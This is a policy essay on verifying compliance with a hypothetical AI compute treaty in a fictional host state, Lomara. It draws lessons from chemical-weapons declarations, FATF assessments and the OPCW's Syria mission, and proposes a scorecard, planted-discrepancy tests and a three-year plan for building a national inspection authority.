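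**Trade records.** A declaration submitted on time can still be wrong, so a better test is to compare it with another state's record. When a member exports a chemical listed in the Convention, both the exporter and the importer may have to declare the quantity. The World Trade Organization explains that a transfer discrepancy arises when the two figures do not match. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*, members declared 817 transfers above the reporting thresholds for 2019, and 581 of them (71%) showed a discrepancy. The discrepancies involved 92 states, and the rates in earlier years were similar.

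Most of these mismatches probably have innocent causes. A cargo that leaves port in late December may arrive in January, so the two countries declare it in different years, or one country may count the weight of a whole mixture and the other only the listed chemical in it. But when the declarations for seven transfers in ten don't match, a diverted shipment doesn't stand out. The OPCW's members have adopted guidelines to make their reporting more uniform, and a fall in the share of mismatches would be better evidence that the authorities are working than another dozen courses.

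Accelerators should be easier to match than chemicals because they have serial numbers. If the exporting state's list has 1,500 numbers and Lomara's register has 1,460 of them, officials can allow a month for chips in transit and then ask about each of the 40 that are missing.

**Prosecutions.** In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies that had exported isopropanol to Syria without the required licenses. Isopropanol is a common solvent and an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. The case is an effect in the full sense, since officials found an illegal transfer and a court punished it. Belgium's one-day delay looks minor by comparison.

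The number of prosecutions is a poor target. American prosecutors used the country's chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of a woman her husband had an affair with. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law didn't cover what she did. Her case would have added to America's count without making anyone safer from chemical weapons. A lack of prosecutions is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that companies are honest or that inspectors aren't looking.

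**Inspections received.** In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 member states, 130 of them at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The other 154 members received none, mostly because they have little or nothing to inspect. The OPCW decides how many inspections to hold, so we can learn little about a state from how many it receives. India's NACWC lists 25 inspections for 2019, seven for 2020 and 22 for 2023. The 2020 drop was surely due to the pandemic, not to a change in India's authority. The OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 but warned in March that travel costs and security problems might prevent some of them.

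The inspectors' findings would be far more useful than the frequency of their visits, but inspection reports are confidential. States can still publish some of their own record. The UK government, for example, issues an annual report that gives the dates on which its authority sent each declaration to the OPCW. Lomara could do the same and add the number of errors it corrected before submission.

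### Separate grades for laws and results

Governments that fight money laundering have worked on this measurement problem for longer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations for national systems, such as requiring banks to identify their customers. Since 2013 its assessors have given each country two sets of grades.

The first set of grades, for technical compliance, covers laws and institutions, and each recommendation is graded on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. The second set covers effectiveness. Assessors grade 11 outcomes, such as whether the country investigates and punishes money launderers, as high, substantial, moderate or low. The assessors, who are officials from other countries, first read the laws, then visit for about two weeks to question police, prosecutors and banks. The country has to prove with statistics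 and real cases that its system works, so it can be marked down despite excellent laws if its officials can't name a single investigation.

The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into their laws, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries assessed got only low or moderate grades for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. A single combined score would have hidden much of this failure in practice behind the progress on laws. A new round of assessments began in 2024, and the first reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, followed in late 2025.

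Bad grades can have financial consequences. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until they carry out an agreed plan. It listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022 and asked it to show, among other things, a sustained increase in money laundering investigations and prosecutions. It removed the country in February 2024. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is put on the list.

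Such pressure also makes the grades less trustworthy, because a government that needs more prosecutions to leave the list can get them by pursuing minor cases. Halliday, Levi and Reuter concluded in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) that the assessments offered little evidence that the rules reduced crime. Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) that many of the FATF's "outcomes" are really activities and outputs. In a 2020 article he estimated that anti-money laundering policy as a whole affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances.

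This criticism is damaging if the FATF's grades are meant to measure crime. It is weaker against grading laws and practice separately, which still exposes countries that have only the laws. Results would also be easier to check under an AI treaty, at least for chips. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so nobody can check what share the police miss. But an inspectorate can recount the accelerators in Lomara's data center after the authority has counted them and see how many errors the authority missed.

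### Institutions that only look right

Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews offered an explanation for this gap in *Looking Like a State* (2013). They argued that a weak government can copy the laws, offices and job titles of a strong one and gain legitimacy and aid money without being able to do the work. They called this isomorphic mimicry, borrowing the idea from biology, where some harmless snakes have evolved the colors of venomous ones and predators leave them alone.

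Donors encourage mimicry by rewarding what they can see. It is quicker to check that a country has an anti-corruption agency than to find out whether ministers still take bribes. In a separate book, Andrews cites Uganda, whose anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100 in an index by the non-profit Global Integrity while corruption remained widespread. Andrews and his two co-authors also warn against "premature load bearing", giving a new institution so much work that it collapses or pretends to do the work.

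Lomara's parliament could easily pass the act with every provision in the model, and the minister could appoint nine people who all attend the courses. Each March, the declarations officer could then copy the company's figure into the treaty's form and send it a week early. Lomara would be among the best members on laws, training and punctuality, even though nobody had checked the figure.

In one reply to this argument, *Of Institutions and Butterflies* (Philipp Krause, 2013) argues that copying often isn't bad. Rich countries copy one another's institutions too, and an office that starts as an imitation may become competent later. A more determined official in Lomara could use a law that had sat unused, instead of spending years getting a bill through parliament. The reply is persuasive for laws but weaker for staff, because an inspector who copies figures for five years gets worse at inspecting.

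It is also too easy to call any failed reform mimicry after the event. A new authority that has found no false declarations in its first year may only be pretending to verify, or it may just be new. The charge is fair only if someone decides in advance what a working authority would have done by a given date, and then checks.

*Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation* (2013) advises governments to start from a problem that local people recognize, try small solutions, and adjust them as they learn. This remedy is harder to fit to a treaty, which can't let every member invent its own declaration because the inspectorate has to add up the figures. The treaty could set the form and the deadline but let Lomara decide how to check whether its figures are true. Lomara's energy ministry might rely on its meters, while Kenya might do better with its tax office.

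### A scorecard for an AI compute authority

No AI treaty has such a scorecard, so the one below is a proposal. The international inspectorate would fill it in once a year, because donors, trainers and the authority itself all have an interest in showing good results. It should complete the first scorecard before any help arrives, to provide a baseline for measuring improvement.

| Indicator | Kind | How Lomara could game it | Defence |
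|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trained staff who are still in post and pass a test | Activity | Coach one good official for every test | The inspectorate picks who takes it |
| 2. Legal powers that officials have used in the past year | Output | Make one friendly visit and record it as a compulsory entry | Read the file and ask the operator |
| 3. Declarations on time | Output | Send one easy part before the deadline | Count the date of the last part |
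| 4. Serial numbers that match the exporter's list | Output | Copy the exporter's list into the register | Lomara hands in its own list first |
| 5. Errors found before the declaration goes out | Effect | Invent trivial errors and correct them | Count missing chips and rentals, not typing mistakes |
| 6. Share of the inspectorate's findings that the authority had already made | Effect | Add findings after the visit | The authority seals its list before the visit |
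| 7. Planted discrepancies found | Effect | Get a tip-off, or report everything as suspicious | Limit who knows, and count false alarms |
| 8. Penalties for false declarations | Effect | Fine a small firm for late forms | Publish the reason and the value at stake, and set no target |

The inspectorate should publish one grade for the first four results and another for the last four, much as the FATF does. It should not add all eight together, because a high mark for punctuality could then offset a failure to notice missing chips.

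The sixth indicator can even give a rough idea of what everyone has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the authority finds *A* errors, the inspectorate finds *B*, and *C* of them are the same, then

estimated total = A × B ÷ C.

Suppose Lomara's inspectors find 12 errors and the inspectorate finds eight, six of which (75%) were already on Lomara's sealed list. The estimated total is then 12 / 0.75 = 16. The two teams together found 14, so about two errors remain. The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the two teams work independently. Both might overlook a well-hidden hall, so the real total is probably higher. With numbers this small, the result is only a guide to whether the authority is improving from year to year.

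The scorecard must also reward the authority for finding problems. If the authority finds that 670 accelerators are missing, its score should go up, even though the discovery embarrasses Lomara. An authority that loses its grant or reputation whenever it finds a problem will soon find fewer of them. For the same reason, a low score in the first three years should bring more help, and the inspectorate should save public criticism for a government that refuses the tests or ignores the results.

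### Planting a discrepancy

An unannounced test with a planted error is the strongest of the eight indicators, because the inspectorate knows the right answer. In 2007 undercover investigators from GAO set up a fake company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a license to buy radioactive material. They received the license within 28 days, then altered it so that they could order more than it allowed. When they tried the same with Maryland's regulator, officials insisted on visiting the premises first, and the investigators withdrew the application. Both regulators had adequate laws on paper, so a review of the legislation would probably not have revealed the difference.

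The simplest test for Lomara uses only records. Suppose exporting states send their lists of chips to the inspectorate, which passes them on to Lomara. Once a year, the inspectorate adds 200 false serial numbers to a list without telling anyone in Lomara, including the company listed as receiving the chips. The company will truthfully say that it never received them. Any official who compares the exporter's list with the company's records will notice the discrepancy, so if the authority reports nothing, it probably didn't compare them. The inspectorate should reveal the test as soon as it has the authority's written findings, before anyone fines an innocent company.

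A second test, which requires the company's help, checks whether inspectors look in the racks. A senior manager, protected by a sealed letter from the inspectorate, lists 200 chips that are not in the building, equal to 1% of Lomara's original 20,000. If the inspectors ask, the manager has a plausible story, perhaps that the chips went away for repair, and a matching delivery note. To pass, the inspectors must record that the chips are missing and ask for proof from the repair firm. Lomara's act makes a knowingly false declaration a crime, so it would need an exception for such tests. The inspectorate must also correct the company's list before the real declaration goes out.

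The size of the planted gap affects how well the test separates careful teams from lazy ones. By the sampling formula used earlier, if 1% of the chips are missing, a careful team that checks 298 chips has a 95% chance of finding the gap, while a lazy team that checks only 59 has a 45% chance. If 5% were missing, even the lazy team would find the gap 95% of the time, and the test would hardly distinguish the two.

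One pass at 1% is weak evidence as well. If the inspectorate starts by assuming that the team is equally likely to be careful or lazy, one pass raises the probability of a careful team to 68%, two passes raise it to 82% and three to 91%. A single failure is stronger evidence, because a careful team seldom fails, and it raises the probability of a lazy team to 92%. The inspectorate should therefore look into a failure straight away, but wait for about three passes before it relaxes its own checks.

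The company also learns from this second test whether Lomara's inspectors can catch it. If they miss the 200 chips, the manager knows that real ones could disappear unnoticed. The inspectorate should run this test only every second or third year, shortly before one of its own full visits, so that the company can't exploit what it has learned. The paper test can run every year.

The authority could also pass by treating everything as suspicious. Some tests should therefore contain no planted error, as in the yearly exercise proposed for the shared engineers, and the inspectorate should count the authority's false accusations. A company facing three baseless accusations a year will stop cooperating and will have a fair complaint to take to Lomara's ministers.

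## Verifying before the authority is ready, with a three-year plan for one host state

Those tests need inspectors to take them, and Lomara may not have any when the company switches on its new halls.

### Building a hall and building an office

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it set up its first Colossus data center in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days in 2024, then doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92. Most sites take longer, because few companies find a building ready for them. The table compares three sites with three efforts to equip a government.

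| Project | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | Work begins in an existing factory | First 100,000 chips | 122 days (xAI) |
| Stargate UAE | Agreement of May 2025 | First 200 MW, expected December 2026 (Epoch AI) | 19 months |
| DayOne campus, Johor | Cleared land | 473 MW, partly inferred (Epoch AI) | A little over 3 years |
| COMPASS cycle | Choice of states that already have an authority | Final report | 3 years |
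| Algeria's chemical laboratory | Request for help | OPCW status | 10 years |
| Kenya's chemical weapons law | Membership in 1997 | Still a draft in July 2025 | 28 years so far |

The rows aren't quite comparable, since the UAE figure runs from a political agreement to a forecast and the Johor one starts from bare ground. But a company with land and power could probably add 70 MW in about 18 months. The three years allowed for Lomara's authority is also a guess, and an optimistic one compared with Algeria's ten. If both guesses are right, the enlarged site would run for 18 months before Lomara could inspect it alone, long enough for about a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

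### Syria, where the inspectors came first

Syria has had foreign inspectors for years without a national authority that could do its share of the work. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under Russian and American pressure, to avert American air strikes after a suspected chemical attack near Damascus, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The OPCW and the UN each wanted to lead the operation. Former OPCW head Uzumcu (2024) says in *Uzumcu Berlin speech* that they settled on a joint mission under a coordinator who reported to both, and that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into its fund.

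The joint mission dealt successfully with what Syria had declared, which was about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other countries destroyed everything that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But Bashar al-Assad's government had left things out of its declaration. OPCW staff listed 26 problems with it and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

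Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. OPCW teams began visiting in March 2025. In June the two sides signed an agreement on legal protection for OPCW staff, and in October Syria set up a new National Authority and the OPCW returned to Damascus permanently. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW suspects more than 100 others. It had visited just over 20 by May 2026, and at that pace visiting the rest would take nearly five more years.

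In August 2025 experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the National Authority to keep them safe where they were, and both sides postponed a visit because the area was dangerous. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and the officials accompanying the inspectors said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day the government said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where inspectors saw parts that may have come from them.

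The army opened an investigation, and by May Syria had passed on only preliminary findings. Someone may have sold the cylinders as scrap without knowing what they were, or may have got rid of them deliberately. The National Authority was two months old when they disappeared, and it apparently had no control over what happened on an army base. The OPCW already had staff in Damascus, but their presence didn't prevent the disappearance.

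The inspectors had to leave Syria on 17 March after threats against several locations, and returned in the spring. Syria's ambassador told the Security Council in September that Israeli strikes had at times stopped the destruction work completely, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

Results improved in May, when a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*, Syria amended its declaration in June, the OPCW's Executive Council approved the destruction plan in July, and inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs in August. The Council also restored Syria's voting and other rights, which members had suspended in 2021. The bombs were empty, as the American delegate told the Security Council, so destroying them removed less danger than the headlines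 suggest. Still, three months from discovery to destruction is quick for a problem that had been stuck for a decade.

OPCW experts had been asking Syria about the gaps since 2014, so their skills can't explain the change in pace. The main difference was a government that opened the sites, though the OPCW also had more money.

### What the outsiders could not replace

Foreigners supplied most of the expertise. They interviewed witnesses, tested samples in laboratories abroad and scanned more than 50,000 pages of documents that Syria handed over in January. A UN agency handled logistics, and donors had given or pledged €64.3 million by May. Even so, the work was slow. Inspectors took four samples on 11 January, and the report on them went to the Syrian authorities on 11 May.

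Only Syria could issue visas, provide armed escorts, open the sites, guard a cylinder between a tip-off and a visit, and declare what it had. The new government did the first three, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In November 2025 the OPCW's Director-General sent members a list of Syria's needs, covering safety equipment, experts, training and the minimum conditions for a site visit. He reminded them that under the Convention the state declares and the OPCW checks. Six months later Syria still hadn't sent its written comments on the list, perhaps because it lacked the office that had to write them.

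Donors are now turning their attention to that office. In September the American delegate said that the OPCW's fund covered expected costs for 2026 and 2027, and urged governments to support Syria's own capabilities directly. In November Syria discussed training for its teams with Germany and asked for a joint timetable to finish the work (Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*). *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), published by the Syrian state news agency, reports that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that month that her staff had found more suspected equipment and that she and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work. There is no sign yet of faster progress on the 19 problems that were open in May.

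Lomara is not at war and has no hidden arsenal, and one data center is far easier to search than a hundred military sites. But its evidence is easier to lose, because the company could delete a month of job logs in a second, while scrapping 75 cylinders took a truck and left parts behind.

### Interim measures

Lomara could use five measures while its own staff learn. No treaty provides for any of them, so they are proposals.

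| Measure | Strength | Weakness | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconded inspectors | They can read job logs from the first week | They have no powers of their own, and their government can recall them | An agreement with the sending state, and appointment as officials of Lomara |
| Records from chip sellers and customs | Two lists from different sources to compare | They miss smuggled chips and say nothing about use | Customs law for imports; a sales contract or customs agreement for the seller's list |
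| Power metering | It runs day and night and needs no specialist | It reveals only large gaps | The electricity supply contract or energy law |
| Conditions on chip deliveries | The company loses money until it complies | They lose force with the last delivery | Lomara's import permits or site license; the supplier state's export law |
| Fingerprints of the job logs | Officials who can't read a log can still protect it | The log may have been false from the start | An interim decree or license condition |

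Seconded inspectors are the only measure on the list that brings skill, so they're the hardest to obtain. The OPCW's 2025 agreement with Syria, which protects its staff while they work there, is a good starting point for the legal text. Lomara should also appoint each inspector as a temporary official with a right of entry. A local official should work beside every inspector from the first day, so that if the inspectors have to leave in a week, as the OPCW's staff did in March, somebody at least knows where the records are and how to continue the register.

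The seller's list is valuable because the company in Lomara doesn't write it. Customs already has the right to see shipping papers, but usually not the records of a manufacturer or dealer abroad. The cheapest solution is a clause in the purchase contract that makes the seller send Lomara the serial numbers before the chips leave. Lomara can require that clause before it grants an import permit.

A fingerprint, which engineers call a hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes even one digit of the file, the string changes too. The company would compute a fingerprint of each day's job logs and send it to the ministry, which would learn nothing about the customers from it. If inspectors later asked for the logs of 3 March, the company would have to produce a file that gives the same string. The company could still falsify a log on the day, but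 it would have to decide what to hide before knowing what anyone would ask.

Conditions on deliveries can also slow the site down. The enlargement would add 47,000 chips to the 20,000 already there. Suppose Lomara issues import permits for four equal lots of 11,750, each only after its officials have registered the lot before. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take this long:

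| Chips installed | Days for the run |
|---|---|
| 20,000 (original hall) | 145 |
| 31,750 (after the first lot) | 91 |
| 43,500 (second) | 67 |
| 55,250 (third) | 52 |
| 67,000 (fourth) | 43 |

With one lot installed, the run lasts as long as the interval between quarterly visits, so inspectors would have a chance to see it under way. With two or more, a customer could start and finish between visits. It therefore makes sense to allow the first lot under interim rules and hold the other three until the law is in force. Even with one lot, well-tuned programs running at 50% would finish in 73 days, so officials should collect the meter readings and log fingerprints every month.

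### Twelve quarters

The plan starts when the company applies to enlarge the site to 100 MW. It assumes that the government wants the authority to work, that the company needs 18 months to build, and that the lots arrive in quarters 7 to 10. It uses the staff and money budgeted earlier for the twelve-person authority.

| Quarter | Stage | Test for passing | Sign of failure | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
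| 1 | Gap assessment | The government publishes the failed areas, with a deadline and a named official for each | Ministries argue over whose problem it is | The prime minister names the officials; donors buy no equipment until then |
| 2 | Interim decree | An official enters the hall on a day's notice and checks one old log against its fingerprint | The decree names nobody to enforce it, or the company sues | Write the same duties into the license for the new halls |
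| 3–4 | Recruitment | Six staff are on the state's payroll and an engineer has passed the log exercise | No engineer applies, or new staff still report to the energy ministry | Raise the pay or share an engineer with a neighbor; move the reporting line |
| 3–6 | Law | A committee date by the end of quarter 4 and a vote by the end of quarter 6 | No committee date | Hold the second lot and introduce a shorter bill |
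| 4–8 | Joint inspections | Lomara's team leads the last two visits, and the visitors correct no finding that matters | The visitors still pick the chips and write the report | Add two joint visits, with the visitors forbidden to speak first |
| 9–10 | Solo inspections | A repeat check a week later finds little that Lomara missed | The team misses planted gaps or calls everything suspicious | Return to joint visits for two quarters |
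| 7–12 | Transfer of costs | Twelve months of salaries without donor money | The fee comes late, or the treasury keeps it | Use the reserve, and make payment a condition of running the new halls |

**Quarter 1.** The log order comes in the first week, followed by the self-assessment and the team's visit described earlier. The last month is for negotiating who fixes what, which shows early whether any minister cares about the work.

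**Quarter 2.** The decree has to rest on an existing act of parliament, such as an electricity or customs act, or a court will strike it down. The decree requires the chip register, the monthly fingerprints and entry for named officials, including the visiting engineer. Violations can bring fines or the loss of a license but not prison. The decree should expire at the end of quarter 8, so that ministers can't treat it as a substitute for the law.

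**Quarters 3 and 4.** The six staff paid by the treasury start first. Donors pay for the rest only once those six have desks outside the energy ministry. The first engineer goes on the placement abroad while the visiting engineer and the second engineer read Lomara's own logs together. The government introduces the bill in quarter 3, while the company still needs permits.

**Quarters 4 to 8.** The visitors lead the first joint inspection while Lomara's staff watch. On the second, each team checks its own random sample, and they compare results that evening. Lomara's team leads the inspections after that. The first lot of chips arrives in quarter 7. Lomara's officers record the chips at the port, so that quarter's inspection can check the list against the chips in the racks.

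**Quarters 9 and 10.** The visitors stay away while Lomara inspects. If a treaty is in force, the international inspectorate repeats part of the check. Otherwise, the state that lent the engineer could send two people for three days. The site also reaches full size in these quarters, so Lomara should be ready to delay the last lot if its team fails.

In quarters 11 and 12, the visiting engineer returns for one month, reads the same logs as Lomara's engineers without seeing their notes, and then compares findings with them. Donors stopped paying at the end of quarter 8, so by the end of quarter 12 the authority has accounts for a full year without donor money. The plan ends with two tests, a week without the supplier and a mock inspection with one day's warning. If the authority fails either, a fourth year of part-time help is cheaper than starting again.

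### If the bill stalls

Suppose the coalition collapses in quarter 4. The bill lapses, the election takes up quarter 5, and the new ministers have other priorities. By the end of quarter 6, parliament hasn't voted.

Much of the plan continues. The decree is still in force, six people still get a state salary, and the visiting engineer still has an agreement. The first lot arrives in quarter 7 and the officers register it. But Lomara lacks the act's prison terms, search warrants and right of entry for foreign inspectors.

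The second lot then waits at the seller's warehouse. The three undelivered lots total 35,250 chips, which would earn roughly $300 million a year at the rents assumed earlier, so the company has a strong reason to want the bill passed. It has an equally strong reason to press the minister to issue the permits without the bill, and a minister who wants the electricity sales may agree. Lomara should write the condition into the site license in quarter 2, before anyone pours concrete. The seller's contract should repeat the condition so that one ministry can't waive it alone.

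In quarter 7 the government introduces a shorter bill with four parts: access to records, entry by warrant, penalties for false declarations, and the authority's independence and budget. Harder questions, such as customers abroad and the treaty's technical limits, go into a second bill. In quarter 8 the cabinet renews the decree once, for a year, if the parent act allows it. If the government can't make the operator's fee a license condition, donors could cover it for up to a year, paying each quarter only after the bill has advanced a stage.

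If parliament passes the short bill in quarter 10, the remaining lots will arrive about a year late, and the authority will have had longer to practice on a smaller site. If parliament rejects the bill or the decree runs out first, Lomara should keep the site at 31,750 chips and ask the sending state to continue quarterly visits with the company's consent. Lomara's declaration that year should mark every figure its officials had no power to check, so the other members know which ones depend on the company's own reporting.
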